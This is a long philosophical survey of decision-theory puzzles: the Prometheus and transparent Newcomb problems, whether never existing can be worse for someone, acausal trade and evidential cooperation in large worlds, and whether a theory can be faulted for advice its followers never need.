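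One commenter objects that embryos can't think. People who have heard of Newcomb's problem can resolve in advance to take one box, but Prometheus judged the woman before she could resolve anything. Another commenter replies by asking what we should say if Omega had filled the transparent box before the agent was born. The timing makes no difference to a follower of FDT, because the forecast depends on what her decision procedure returns, whenever she runs it. It does matter to someone whose reason for taking one box is that she would have committed to it earlier, since the woman had no chance to commit before Prometheus chose.

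The two problems also differ in who exists to compare winnings. Suppose Prometheus had 1,000 blueprints of each kind. At the accuracy above, he created 990 people who take one box and get $100 each, and 10 who take both and get $200 each. In the transparent problem, people who leave the small box usually end up far richer than people who take both, and those who favour one box often point this out. In the Prometheus problem, they can make the same point only if they count the 990 two-box blueprints he never used as people who did badly.

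The commenter Aris Katsaris argues this point with a harsher version of Prometheus, who creates only people he predicts would choose horrible self-mutilation over a million dollars. If Prometheus's predictions are right 99.99% of the time, there may be about 10,000 self-mutilators for every person who takes the money. Katsaris would take the money anyway, because he thinks the ratio is irrelevant to someone who already knows which kind of person he is.

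### Taking one's existence as given

Several commenters thought that because the woman knows she exists, the probability that she exists is 1, and no choice of hers can lower it. But one participant thinks it dangerous to update on one's own existence at all. A positive medical test makes a patient more confident that she is ill and a negative one makes her less confident, and before the test, these two possible changes balance. A person can never observe that she doesn't exist, so no opposite update can balance the one she makes from observing that she exists.

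This worry is reasonable when something is still unknown, such as how strict Prometheus was. But the woman isn't trying to estimate anything. Both sides agree that she exists and that Prometheus expected her to take one box. They disagree about whether she should rank her options by what each would bring her now or by how well each policy does across all the blueprints.

It is unclear whether an agent's own existence counts as an observation that a follower of UDT sets aside. One commenter first read the theory as telling an agent to do what is best for every copy of herself who faces the decision. Copies who never exist don't face it, and each of the others gets $200 by taking both boxes. The commenter began to doubt this reading after noticing that it would apparently recommend taking both boxes in the ordinary Newcomb problem too.

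If UDT means following the policy that looked best beforehand, a woman who follows it takes one box, provided that her prior leaves open whether she will exist and that she prefers to exist. But "beforehand" is purely hypothetical here, because no woman ever existed who was waiting to hear whether Prometheus would create her. In the transparent game, someone about to play can want a full box and worry about the forecast.

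### Evolution instead of Prometheus

The second half of the essay replaces Prometheus with natural selection. We exist because our ancestors had children, and they had children partly because of traits that we have inherited. HonoreDB argues that if a box is full because its owner will leave the other one, then a person exists, in the same sense, because she will have many children. Any theory that recommends taking one box would therefore also recommend having as many children as possible, by cheating or violence if necessary. HonoreDB finds this repugnant and asks readers to refute it. Even if the argument worked, an agent could weigh her reduced chance of having existed against everything else she cares about.

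The first reply is that evolution doesn't predict what a particular person will decide, and that staying childless doesn't make anyone retroactively less likely to have been born. HonoreDB answers that a predictor doesn't need to think. Suppose Omega finds the past player who most resembles you and fills the box if that player took only one box. This shouldn't change the advice as long as the resemblance is close enough.

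Another commenter argues that if you have a 95% chance of choosing as the other player did, Omega can predict your choice with 95% accuracy by copying that player's. But if the players Omega copies are your parents, and having a child counts as taking one box, then you know from your own existence that they took one box. The box is therefore full whatever you do, and the 5% of people who choose differently from their parents collect the extra money.

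HonoreDB replies that the same reasoning would have us take both boxes whenever we see a full one. This seems right. A follower of FDT leaves the small box in the transparent problem even though she can see the million, so she can't dismiss the evolution argument just by pointing out that she has already been born. She has to show that her ancestors' actions don't depend on what her decision procedure returns.

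One way to show this is to compare evolution with the smoking lesion. A woman's decision to stay childless may be evidence that she carries genes that people seldom pass on, much as smoking is evidence of the lesion, but it doesn't change which genes she carries. FDT recommends smoking, so it can recommend staying childless. A defender of HonoreDB's argument answered that the lesion only produces an urge, while the survival of a woman's genes depends on her final decision. Her decision does affect whether she passes her genes on, but it doesn't affect whether her ancestors passed them on to her.

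Her ancestors had also never considered HonoreDB's argument, so they are a poor guide to what anyone would conclude from it. One commenter describes a planet where ancestors would be a better guide. Conditions there stay almost exactly the same for an unimaginable number of generations, and no generation can leave a message for the next. A person there would have good reason to think that her ancestors had reached her own conclusion, because each generation would work through the same argument in the same circumstances. HonoreDB suggests that our ancestors faced the same choice in more general terms, since people have always been able to talk themselves out of having children. That makes the link between their decisions and hers even looser, because people may reach the same general decision for quite different reasons.

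Parents, unlike evolution, sometimes make forecasts. Katsaris imagines a mother who had a child only because she was 99.9% certain that the child would support the Boston Celtics. Katsaris thinks it would be insane for the child to support the team in order to have existed. FDT doesn't normally require this. A mother who expects her child to share the family's enthusiasm hasn't worked out how the child would reason about that expectation, so her forecast doesn't depend on the child's reasoning. If she had somehow worked it out in detail, the child would be in the same position as the woman with the two boxes.

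### A father who faced the same choice

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz describes a man deciding whether to have children. He is sure that they would make him miserable, though he would rather live miserably than never have existed. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If he follows FDT too, he reasons that had FDT recommended staying childless, his father would probably have stayed childless, and he himself would not exist. So he has children and is miserable. A follower of CDT treats his father's choice as settled and stays childless.

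Schwarz gives no figures, but the LessWrong contributor Heighn does in *Defending Functional Decision Theory*. Heighn values a childless life at $1,000,000, a life with children at $100,000 and, implicitly, never existing at zero. The first row below uses Heighn's assumption of a 99% chance that the father made the same choice as the son. The other rows repeat the calculation with lower probabilities.

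| Chance that the father's choice matches the son's | Value of having children | Value of staying childless |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | $99,000 | $10,000 |
| 95% | $95,000 | $50,000 |
| 90% | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| 50% | $50,000 | $500,000 |

With these values, FDT recommends having children only if the chance of a match is above 10/11, or about 91%. Schwarz stipulates only a "significant probability" that the son would not exist, which may not be enough. The threshold is lower if the misery is milder. If a life with children were worth $900,000, a 53% chance would be enough.

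Some of Schwarz's readers think the case is impossible. The son has children because his own existence is at stake, so if the father chose for the same reason, the grandfather must have faced the choice too, and so on back. The first man in the line would have had no such reason and would have stayed childless. Schwarz replies that he never said the father certainly faced the same choice, only that the son has reason to believe it. This reply seems good enough. The belief can't be true of every generation, but the line could have started with a man who held it falsely. Under FDT, what a person should do depends on what he believes, so this man should still have had children.

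It is harder to say whether the case counts against FDT. If two sons had the same father, the one who follows FDT would get $100,000 and the one who follows CDT would get $1,000,000. Heighn calls this comparison unfair because only the FDT follower's choice is linked to his father's, and proposes a version in which the father used whatever procedure the son uses. In that version, followers of FDT exist and are miserable, while followers of CDT almost never exist, which Heighn counts in FDT's favor.

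Heighn also offers a reversed case in which the father followed CDT, and says that sons who follow FDT would then live happily while sons who follow CDT would not exist. This argument fails because both sons have the same father. If he followed CDT and faced this choice, he would probably have had neither of them.

*Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, by the blogger Omnizoid, objects that once someone exists, it no longer matters to him what proportion of people like him exist. By having children, the son would give up a happy life for an existence he already has. Heighn answers a similar objection by saying that if the son exists and always chooses as his father did, he will have children, so there is little left to decide. That holds only if the match is perfect. If the son's choice matches his father's only 99% of the time, he can still stay childless, and he would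 then be one of the 1% who choose differently.

This case is more awkward for FDT than the transparent Newcomb problem is. A woman who takes the full box and leaves the $1,000 beside it goes home with $1,000,000, which followers of CDT rarely do. The miserable son gives up $900,000 and gains nothing that his childless brother lacks. His only defense is that when fathers and sons reason alike, hardly any followers of CDT are born, and that justifies his choice only if people who are never born have missed something.

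### Can never existing be worse for someone?

A commenter on *The Omnizoid Heighn FDT Debate 1* asks how someone who doesn't exist could have a utility function that values existence. Another commenter replies that we can describe a person's values hypothetically even if that person never exists. The reply explains whose preferences the calculation uses, but not why never existing should get a value of zero, or any value.

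Derek Parfit and John Broome doubted that existence can be better for a person than non-existence. If it were better for her to exist, they reasoned, it would have been worse for her never to have existed. But if she had never existed, there would have been nobody for whom anything could be worse. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2012), in *Better to be than not to be?*, reject the first step of this argument. A comparison of what is better for a person involves the person as well as the two states of affairs. Because she exists, existing can be better for her than not existing. If she had never existed, the comparison would have lacked the person, and nothing would have been worse for her.

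Arrhenius and Rabinowicz explain such a comparison using the *fitting-attitudes* analysis of value, on which something is valuable if it is fitting to favour it. Existing is better for a person if it is fitting to prefer, for her sake, that she exists. The comparison doesn't require her to have any level of well-being in a world where she doesn't exist. Melinda Roberts and Matthew Adler, whom Arrhenius and Rabinowicz count among those who think existence can be better for someone, instead give people a well-being of zero in worlds where they don't exist. Critics reply that a person who doesn't exist has no well-being at all, which is different from having a well-being of zero.

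Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2015) go further than Arrhenius and Rabinowicz. In *On the social and personal value of existence*, they argue that never existing can be worse for a potential person who would have had a good life. Greaves and Cusbert (2021), in *Comparing existence and non-existence*, consider the argument that such comparisons must fail because merely possible people have no being of any kind. They find its main premise too strong, since it implies that no world is better than any other for anyone. This removes one reason for siding with Broome, but doesn't show that he is wrong.

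### The calculations without a value for non-existence

If Broome is right, we might try to leave never existing out of the sum, but that has the same effect as giving it a value of zero, so the result depends on where we put zero on the scale. If we lower the value of both of the son's possible lives by $600,000, they are worth −$500,000 and $400,000. At a 99% match, having children now comes to 0.99 × −$500,000 = −$495,000 and staying childless to 0.01 × $400,000 = $4,000. The recommendation switches from having children to staying childless, even though the difference in value between the two lives is still $900,000.

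We could instead compare the policies only in the cases where the agent exists. The son then compares $100,000 with $1,000,000 and stays childless, and the woman compares $100 with $200 and takes both boxes. These results don't depend on the zero point, and they agree with CDT. So if never existing has no place on the scale and only the agent's own good counts, neither problem gives the agent a reason to follow the advice associated with FDT.

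A defender of FDT can reply that utilities represent what an agent prefers, which need not be what is good for her. People have preferences about worlds that don't contain them, such as wanting their children to do well after they die. HonoreDB prefers a universe with HonoreDB in it. The son can assign a number to never existing by asking which gambles he would accept. Heighn's figures imply that the son would be indifferent between a certain life of misery and a gamble with a one in ten chance of a happy life and a nine in ten chance of never having existed. If he has preferences like this, FDT can advise him even if Broome is right. The value doesn't have to be exactly zero, because at a 99% match FDT recommends having children as long as never existing is worth less than about $90,800 on the same scale.

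This rescues the calculation but not Heighn's claim that FDT wins. If Broome is right, the followers of CDT who were never born have lost nothing, and we can compare only the lives of sons who exist. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz's position doesn't help Heighn much. It lets the miserable son say that existing is better for him than never having existed, but the rare childless son can say the same, and the unborn are still no worse off. To count the unborn as losers, Heighn would need something like Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's view.

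An agent could also set aside what is good for her and ask which policy makes the world better. One commenter on the Prometheus problem says that total utilitarians, who want the greatest sum of well-being, should take one box, and average utilitarians should take both. A total utilitarian counts each additional good life as a gain, even if it isn't a gain for the person who lives it. In Schwarz's case, a total utilitarian would also have to count the son's children, who may face the same choice he did and, if they follow FDT, may be miserable for the same reason.

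## Can an agent cooperate with one that does not exist?

Someone who is never born gains nothing from what existing people do, but existing people can still promote the things she would have cared about. Some decision theorists think that doing so can serve existing people's own values, if she would have done the same for them. Such a bargain is a form of *acausal cooperation*, or *acausal trade*, in which agents who cannot affect one another both benefit by reasoning about each other's choices. The LessWrong wiki entry *Acausal trade* describes it as trade without enforcement, in which each party has to predict the other and infer some probability that a suitable partner exists.

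### Helping someone who may not be there

Suppose two agents can never meet, exchange messages or check what the other has done, though each could do something the other would value. Each might reason as follows:

1. An agent may exist who wants something I can provide and can provide something I want.
2. If it exists, it can work out that someone like me may exist and face the same choice.
3. It will help me only if it expects me to help it for this same reason.
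4. So if I help, it probably helps too, and if I don't, it probably doesn't.

In the fourth step, EDT and FDT give an agent a reason to help, but CDT does not, because helping doesn't cause the other agent to do anything.

Suppose helping lowers the agent's payoff by 1, the partner's help raises it by 3, and a partner who exists will reciprocate with probability 0.9. If the partner exists with probability 0.2, helping brings an expected benefit of 0.2 × 0.9 × 3 = 0.54, which is less than the loss of 1. If the probability is 0.5, the expected benefit is 1.35, so helping is worthwhile. The break-even probability is 1/2.7, or about 0.37.

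These figures assume that the partner does nothing for agents who wouldn't help it. A commenter on the 2026 post *Who's afraid of acausal trades* thinks this is the hard part. Suppose someone far away will give money to my favourite charity because he expects me to put an apple in a certain place. If his expectation doesn't depend on what I do, I can keep the apple and the charity still gets the money. In the numerical example, if the partner exists with probability 0.5 but would help a non-helper with probability 0.3, helping adds only 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.3) × 3 = 0.9, which is less than its cost.

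The partner must also find the bargain worthwhile. If it thinks there is only a 0.2 chance that the first agent exists, it will decide not to help by the same calculation, and the first agent was wrong to expect a 0.9 chance of reciprocation. Armstrong (2017) calls a related effect the "double decrease" in *Acausal trade*, a series of LessWrong posts. Doubt about the partner lowers the expected value of its help, and the partner also offers less help because of its own doubt.

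An agent knows that it exists but can't tell a partner it has no contact with, so the partner can only estimate how common such agents are. The post on unusual agents in *Acausal trade* (2017) concludes that there may be no acausal trade at all if every existing agent is unusual enough and their goals differ enough.

### Partners in a large universe

Partners are more likely to exist if the universe is very large. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) starts from Douglas Hofstadter's idea of *superrationality*. According to this idea, someone in a prisoner's dilemma should cooperate with a sufficiently similar opponent because the opponent will then probably cooperate too. A large enough universe probably contains many civilisations that we can never reach, and some of their inhabitants probably reason as we do. If we care about what happens there,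 we can take their values into account, which makes it more likely that they take ours into account.

Oesterheld argues that an agent can have reason to help others who could never benefit it, because others who can help it without getting anything back will then probably do so. His proposal is now usually called *evidential cooperation in large worlds* (ECL). *ECL potential objections and FAQ* states that EDT, FDT and superrationality all arguably support it, though it is unclear how FDT's logical connections extend from exact copies to near-copies.

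Treutlein (2023) gives a formal model in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*. In one example, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5, and each can spend them on either person's goals. Alice gets one unit of utility for each unit either of them spends on her goals. Bob's returns diminish, so *x* units spent on his goals in one place give him √(2*x*). If each spends everything on their own goals, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, or about 3.2. If each instead spends 2 on Bob's goals and the rest on Alice's, Alice gets 8 + 3 = 11 and Bob gets 2 + 2 = 4.

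Both would also gain if each spent any other amount between 1.25 and 2.5 on Bob's goals. Alice would prefer a lower amount and Bob a higher one, but they can't discuss it. Treutlein suggests that they might independently settle on the *Nash bargaining solution*, which maximises the product of the two players' gains over what they would get without a deal. Under it, each would spend about 1.85 on Bob's goals. Treutlein favours this solution because plausible axioms support it, so distant agents looking for a principled answer might also arrive at it.

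In his general model, each agent has a *type*, which covers its values and circumstances. If there are very many agents, and the good that each does simply adds up, a compromise benefits an agent of type *t* when

Σ *p*(*t*′ | *t*) × *G*(*t*′) > *p*(*t* | *t*) × *L*.

The sum covers all the other types, and *p*(*t*′ | *t*) is the probability the agent assigns to any given other agent having type *t*′. *G*(*t*′) is what the agent gains when an agent of that type compromises, and *L* is what it loses when another agent of its own type compromises. The agent's sacrifice in its own universe matters little, because it is one among so many.

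Suppose two types of agent have equal resources, and spending a share *x* of one agent's resources on a type's goals produces √*x* utility for that type. If each type expects half of all other agents to be of the other type, the best compromise is for every agent to give half its resources to the other type's goals, which raises everyone's expected utility by 41%. If each expects only a quarter, every agent gives away a tenth and gains about 5%. If each expects an eighth, the gain is about 1%. Treutlein finds that the gains shrink more slowly with logarithmic returns.

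ECL therefore needs partners who exist somewhere, or at least agents who think that such partners probably exist. If an agent is certain there are no other types, the left side of the inequality is zero and the agent has nothing to gain. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), where some of this research took place, lists further work up to 2025 in its *Overview* but says that ECL is not a current priority.

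### A coin that decides who exists

Suppose a fair coin decides which of two agents will exist, one that cares only about gardens or one that cares only about music. Whichever exists can give up 1 unit of what it values to produce 3 units of what the other would have valued. If each would give, the expected gain before the toss is ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = +1 by either agent's values. The coin then lands and the garden lover exists. It knows that the music lover doesn't, and if it gives, it only loses 1 unit.

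The garden lover cares how many gardens there are, whether or not it exists to see them. We can therefore use its values to compare the two outcomes of the toss without giving its existence any value or deciding whether never existing is bad for someone.

The +1 figure assumes that the music lover would have given too. The garden lover's policies have the following values before the toss, depending on what the music lover would have done if it had existed instead.

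| What the music lover would have done | Garden lover gives | Garden lover refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Given only if the garden lover would have | +1 | 0 |
| Given in any case | +1 | +1.5 |
| Refused in any case | −0.5 | 0 |

Giving is the better policy only in the top row. The dependence doesn't have to be perfect, because a policy of giving is worth having before the toss if the garden lover's willingness to give raises the music lover's chance of giving by more than one third. With a rise from 0 to 0.7, for example, the policy is worth ½ × 0.7 × 3 − ½ = 0.55.

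In the counterfactual mugging, Omega exists whichever way the coin falls and carries out its side of the arrangement. Here, only the agent that was never created could have returned the favour. If the coin chose between two finished programs, the garden lover could read the other program to find out which row applies. If the garden lover knows only that "an agent who loves music" would have existed, many different agents fit that description, and they could belong in different rows.

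A follower of CDT would refuse even in the top row, because the coin has already landed. As with Prometheus's blueprints, no agent existed beforehand to adopt the better policy.

### Insurance that comes too late

Armstrong rejects bargains of this kind. In his version, Omega tells someone that she had a 50% chance of being born as someone else, with radically different values that she finds stupid. He thinks this gives her no reason to promote those values.

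Armstrong argues that "Never-existence insurance always arrives too late." A follower of CDT can gain by committing herself before a Newcomb problem or a counterfactual mugging begins, but she can't do anything before she exists. From her first moment onwards, in his view, a bargain with someone who might have existed instead of her only leaves her worse off.

Someone who pays for ordinary insurance at the end of a year without a fire also gets nothing more for her money. But she signed a contract and had cover during the year, while the garden lover signed nothing. A follower of UDT would answer that signing doesn't matter, because she follows the best policy whether or not anyone had a chance to commit to it. Armstrong doesn't claim to refute this, but says that even if ideal followers of FDT had some abstract reason to honour such deals, an agent that didn't honour them would never gain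 by starting to.

He allows three exceptions, and in each one something that exists lets the agent benefit from the deal. Someone who might be in a simulation that Omega ran before creating anyone could benefit from agreeing, as could someone surrounded by a network of agents who enforce such deals. Someone who cares about other worlds can also bargain with their inhabitants if modal realism is true, but he counts this as ordinary acausal trade, since he sees no philosophical difference between other worlds and unreachable parts of our own.

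Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, describes a harder case in *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*. An agent that wants only paperclips wakes up in control of a universe. Omega says it calculated the millionth digit of π, found it was odd, and so made a universe that can produce either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. If the digit had been even, Omega would have made a universe that could produce either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples, and put an agent that wants only staples in control. The staple lover then asks for control, arguing that both agents would have agreed to swap control before they knew the digit. The staple lover exists, but it could have returned the favour only in a universe that Omega never made.

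Commenters on *A problem about bargaining and logical uncertainty* disagreed about the answer. One argued that an agent who doesn't know whether it has won might agree to swap, because it could turn out to be the loser and receive 10²⁰. Once the winner knows the digit, the loser has nothing left to offer. But then learning the digit lowers the expected winnings whatever the digit turns out to be, which seemed wrong to the commenter. They changed sides more than once and ended up unsure.

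Another argument in the discussion supposes that the paperclip lover can replace itself with a successor before calculating the digit. A successor that will hand over control gives a ½ chance of 10²⁰ paperclips, and one that won't gives a ½ chance of 10¹⁰. If the paperclip lover would choose the first successor, it is hard to see why it should refuse to hand over control itself. The reply is that both agents can calculate the digit, unlike the result of a coin toss, so any plan they share can already take the digit into account.

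Some commenters appealed to other games instead. About half of the digits that Omega might use are even, so if Omega plays this game in many places, staple lovers are in control in about half of them. Handing over control might then be part of a bargain with agents who really can return the favour, which is in effect evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). A critic in the discussion pointed out that this replaces the original problem with a different one.

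### Trading through a shared computation

Non-existent partners play a larger part in Nesov's view of acausal trade. He regards the parties as computations, with the agents in each world only acting on their behalf. UDT has an agent set aside some of what it knows, which he describes as following the policy of a different agent that knows less. An agent deciding how much to set aside is therefore choosing which agent to follow, and this makes updateless choice a kind of acausal trade. Two agents with different goals can also trade this way if both follow a small computation that uses only what they know about each other.

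The garden lover can work out what a shared computation would have told the music lover to do, so Nesov's kind of trade does not require the music lover to exist. But each agent can carry out its half of the trade only in its own world. If the computation recommends giving, the garden lover makes music in the actual world and gets gardens in a world that the coin ruled out. It benefits only if it still cares about that world.

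A go-between can sometimes avoid this requirement. Suppose a third agent doesn't know how the coin fell. It thinks there may be a music lover who would repay it, so it pays the garden lover to make music. The garden lover profits without believing in the music lover, and the go-between takes a loss because there is no music lover to repay it. If the go-between had known how the coin fell, it would have had no reason to pay.

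### Too many possible partners

So far each agent has had one partner, whose values it knows. Real agents would have indefinitely many possible partners who want different things. A commenter on *Who's afraid of acausal trades* supposes that at most one civilisation in 10¹⁰⁰ cares whether there is an apple in a particular place, and that about half of those that care would rather there wasn't. Another commenter compares acausal trade to Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because the possible reward is so large. The wager considers only one god, although others might reward different beliefs.

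In the example with an existence probability of 0.5, the partner's help had an expected value of 1.35. Suppose an equally likely rival would reward the agent just as much for not helping. Helping then yields 1.35 − 1 = 0.35, while not helping yields the full 1.35.

One reply is that the possibilities don't balance exactly. The wiki entry *Acausal trade* points out that people know that many others they have never met have similar goals, problems and ways of thinking. Such evidence can make some partners much more likely than their rivals, though it helps more with other humans than with distant aliens.

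Another reply is that an agent shouldn't try to trade with one partner at a time. Treutlein shows that the outcome is Pareto-optimal only if all the cooperators maximise the same weighted sum of their utilities. In such a sum, strictly opposed goals with equal weight cancel out, and goals that many agents share and few oppose remain. A commenter on *Acausal normalcy* infers that under ECL there is a single best compromise morality, to which a person's own values contribute very little. This resolves the apple case, since nobody would have to put an apple anywhere unless enough agents wanted it there. To cooperate this way, an agent needs a rough picture of what everyone values.

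The compromise still has to be one that the others would choose. Each agent's best choice depends on how the others would respond to its reasoning, and their choices depend on its own, so Treutlein doubts that an agent can first form beliefs about its partners and then choose. He represents such agents with *dependency equilibria*, in which every act a player might perform is optimal given what it indicates about the others' acts. Mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma is a dependency equilibrium. But he proves that any outcome that is better for everyone than an ordinary equilibrium is one too, so players can't use the concept to work out which of these outcomes to expect.

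The Nash bargaining solution would narrow this down if everyone adopted it, but it depends on what would happen without a deal, which Treutlein finds unclear when nobody has actually bargained. A subgroup would also sometimes do better by leaving the general compromise and making its own. And two players who cooperate can leave a third worse off than if nobody had cooperated.

Some possible partners are easier to single out than others. *Counterfactual trade* (owencb, 2015) describes an agent bargaining with whoever would be in the stronger position if their positions were reversed. A commenter, gjm, objects that this reversal may not have a clear meaning. A white slave owner in the early 19th-century United States can hardly identify a world just like his own except that he and one of his slaves have swapped places, because so much of that society would have to be different. In reply to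 the worry that such partners are only imaginary, *Counterfactual trade* suggests that they may be real people elsewhere in a multiverse, and that both sides would easily think of a striking reversal. This gives two people a reason to consider the same bargain if the same things strike them as obvious, but it doesn't settle how either would respond.

Even if we knew how each possible partner would respond, we would still have to decide how likely each one is. A commenter on *ECL potential objections and FAQ* gives an example of how much this could matter. Suppose there is a 10% chance that acausal influence is real, in which case an act's expected value is somewhere between −5 × 10⁵⁰ and 10⁵¹. If acausal influence isn't real, the act is worth 10²⁰. The overall expected value then lies roughly between −5 × 10⁴⁹ and 10⁵⁰, and the 10²⁰, which is the part we understand, makes almost no difference.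 The FAQ replies that uncertainty about distant consequences affects many other decisions too, which is true but doesn't narrow the range.

The objection is more serious for partners who don't exist. Estimates of how many music lovers live in unreachable parts of the universe may be poor, but there is a real number to estimate, and better astronomy or biology might improve the estimates. When a coin toss decides who exists, each possible agent has a probability of one half. Usually there is no coin toss, so an agent that honours bargains with everyone who might have existed in its place has to decide how much weight to give all the values it might have had. Armstrong notes that it might then end up maximising a sum of all possible utility functions, weighted by a prior. No observation could show the agent that it had given the garden lover too much weight and the music lover too little, because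 it already knows that neither exists.

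## Can a decision theory be faulted for advice its followers never need?

Critics usually test a decision theory by describing a situation and asking what the theory recommends there. Some of these situations could never arise for anyone who followed the theory, and others would arise only through extraordinary bad luck. Decision theorists disagree about whether bad advice in such a situation counts against the theory.

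Schwarz thinks a decision theory can be faulted for advice its followers never need. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he describes a man who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. FDT tells the man to refuse, because a blackmailer who had foreseen a refusal would probably have left him alone. Schwarz answers that the man has already received the threat and can't choose not to have received it. He would judge a theory by its results across a wide range of decision problems, however the agent came to face them. He admits he can't prove this is the right test.

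FDT recommends refusing only if the blackmailer is reliable enough. Suppose ruin costs $100,000 and the blackmailer threatens everyone who would pay. Refusing is then the better policy in advance only if he threatens fewer than one refuser in 100,000. A few refusers may still be threatened, and Schwarz is asking what they should do.

In *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, Schwarz says it doesn't matter whether Newcomb problems could easily arise in a world like ours, as long as we clearly understand what one would involve. The philosopher Huw Price doubted that we do. He argued in 1992 that anyone who thinks the contents of the box depend evidentially on her choice must also think they depend on it causally, which the problem rules out.

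Soares takes the opposite view from Schwarz. He thinks the point of building an agent with a particular decision theory is to make bad futures impossible, or at least very unlikely. If a theory's followers can never be in some bad situation, he counts that in its favour.

### One dollar or a hundred

Soares illustrates this in MIRI's email exchange. An agent can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will strike its brain and make it do the opposite of what it would normally do, in which case it also needs a $1,000 hospital visit. According to the problem, the agent knows that it takes the $100 if and only if a ray has struck it.

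A follower of EDT reasons that if it takes the $100, a ray has struck it and it ends up $900 poorer. It therefore takes the $1 unless a ray makes it do the opposite, so its belief about itself is true and the problem is consistent.

A follower of CDT knows that taking the $100 can't cause a ray to have struck, so it takes the $100. Since it does this without being struck, the statement about it was false. The same happens with a follower of FDT. Soares concludes that someone can put a follower of EDT into this problem, and so control its behaviour by telling it facts about itself, but can't do this to a follower of CDT.

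Reversing the statement shows how much control this gives. Suppose the agent believes that it takes the $1 if and only if a ray has struck it. A follower of EDT now takes the $100, and this belief is also true. The EDT follower gets $1 or $100 depending on which of two self-fulfilling beliefs it starts with, while a follower of CDT takes the $100 either way.

But making a situation impossible isn't always an achievement. With a perfect predictor and the full-box rule, CDT makes it impossible for its followers to see a full box. Demski notes in *coherent care* that Soares wrote specifically about making *bad* outcomes inconsistent. We also need a way to tell whether a theory's followers could be in a given situation, which Demski's essay tries to provide.

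### Putting an agent into a problem

Demski contrasts two ways of thinking about decision theory. Someone who gives advice starts from what he calls a *decision-point*, which consists of the agent's beliefs and values at a given moment and the actions available to it. Many philosophers would call this a decision problem. For CDT, the beliefs must include some causal information. As long as the beliefs obey the rules of probability, one cannot tell from a decision-point that the theory's followers would never face it.

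A designer instead wants to know how a decision procedure would perform if she installed it. Demski defines a *decision problem* as a function, possibly with a random element, that takes a whole decision procedure and returns a world:

- decision procedure: decision-point → action
- decision problem: decision procedure → world

The problem can consult the procedure at several decision-points and use the answers, but it can't read the procedure's source code. The world it returns shows what the agent did and how well things turned out. The transparent Newcomb problem with the full-box rule then has three steps:

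1. Ask the procedure what it would do on seeing a full large box.
2. If it would leave the small box, put $1,000,000 in the large one. Otherwise leave the large one empty.
3. Show the procedure the actual boxes, and pay it according to what it takes.

Anyone can carry out these steps with any procedure. CDT yields $1,000 and FDT yields $1,000,000, and a follower of CDT never has to actually find a full box.

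This definition also helps with a dispute about fairness. Soares agrees that if a predictor paid people for following FDT, their winnings would not be evidence about the theory's merits. He and Yudkowsky claim only that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, and both Schwarz and MacAskill complain that Soares and Yudkowsky never define fairness in a way their opponents could accept. In Demski's version, a problem can reward or punish a procedure only for how it would act. That rules out the crudest unfairness, but a problem could still fine a procedure for giving FDT's answer to Newcomb's problem.

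### A smoker who knows her own theory

CDT recommends smoking in the smoking lesion problem, because the lesion causes the cancer and smoking does not. Demski noticed that a woman who follows this advice, and knows that she does, can't accept the problem's statistics.

Suppose that 20% of people have the lesion and that 90% of them smoke, compared with 10% of everyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares set the chance of cancer at 99% with the lesion and 1% without it. About 69% of smokers then get cancer, compared with 4% of non-smokers. But in a population that followed CDT, everyone would smoke, and only 21% of smokers would get cancer. A woman who knows that she follows CDT must either doubt the 69% or believe that it doesn't apply to people like her.

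Demski makes this precise with a condition called *observation calibration*. Let *P* give the true probabilities when a certain procedure is in the problem, and let *Q* be the beliefs that the problem supplies to the procedure along with an observation *o*. The problem is observation-calibrated for that procedure if, for every statement *X*,

*Q*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *o*) whenever *P*(*o*) > 0.

The agent's utility estimates must be accurate in the same way. Demski also assumes that the procedure responds to each observation without memory of earlier ones.

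The smoking lesion fails this test for CDT, because a smoker's chance of cancer is 69% under *Q* but actually 21% for followers of CDT. The transparent Newcomb problem passes, because a follower of CDT sees an empty box and correctly believes that it is empty. The predictor also considers what her procedure would output if she saw a full box, but if the predictor is perfect, that observation has probability zero, so the condition doesn't apply to it. If the predictor sometimes errs, a follower of CDT will occasionally see a full box and correctly believe that it is full.

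Demski argues that we shouldn't blame a theory for doing badly when its followers have been misinformed about the problem. We can fairly compare two theories on problems that are calibrated for both. When a problem can't be calibrated for a theory, he usually takes that as a good sign, because the theory's followers will never face that problem. He allows that it sometimes counts against the theory.

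This also weakens a standard complaint against EDT, that it recommends giving up smoking in the smoking lesion problem. An agent with calibrated beliefs gives probability zero to any act it is certain not to perform, and EDT can't evaluate such acts. One of Demski's remedies is a trembling hand, a small chance that the agent acts by mistake. If followers of EDT slip as often with the lesion as without it, smoking is no evidence of the lesion among them. Their calibrated beliefs then include no link between smoking and cancer, so EDT recommends smoking.

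Defenders of EDT reach the same conclusion with the *tickle defence*, arguing that a woman who notices her urge to smoke learns nothing more about the lesion by smoking. This defence doesn't apply to the cosmic-ray case, where an agent that follows EDT has an accurate belief about itself and still takes $1 instead of $100.

One reader of Demski's essay has the opposite intuitions. This reader finds the smoking lesion fairly well defined, because the correlation is imperfect and someone with a strong urge to smoke can resist it. The same reader considers the transparent problem defective, because no one who sees a full box can take both boxes if the predictor is perfect. But even an imperfect correlation is impossible among followers of CDT, since they all smoke, and the complaint about the transparent problem no longer applies if the predictor is right 99% of the time. Another reader objects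 to how Demski's example mixes the full-box and empty-box rules, but his definitions work with either rule.

Lewis rejected the idea behind calibration. He accepted that a fully rational agent could never face a Newcomb problem if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought decision theory should also cover partly rational agents, since we can ask what they should choose and whether their way of choosing will serve them well.

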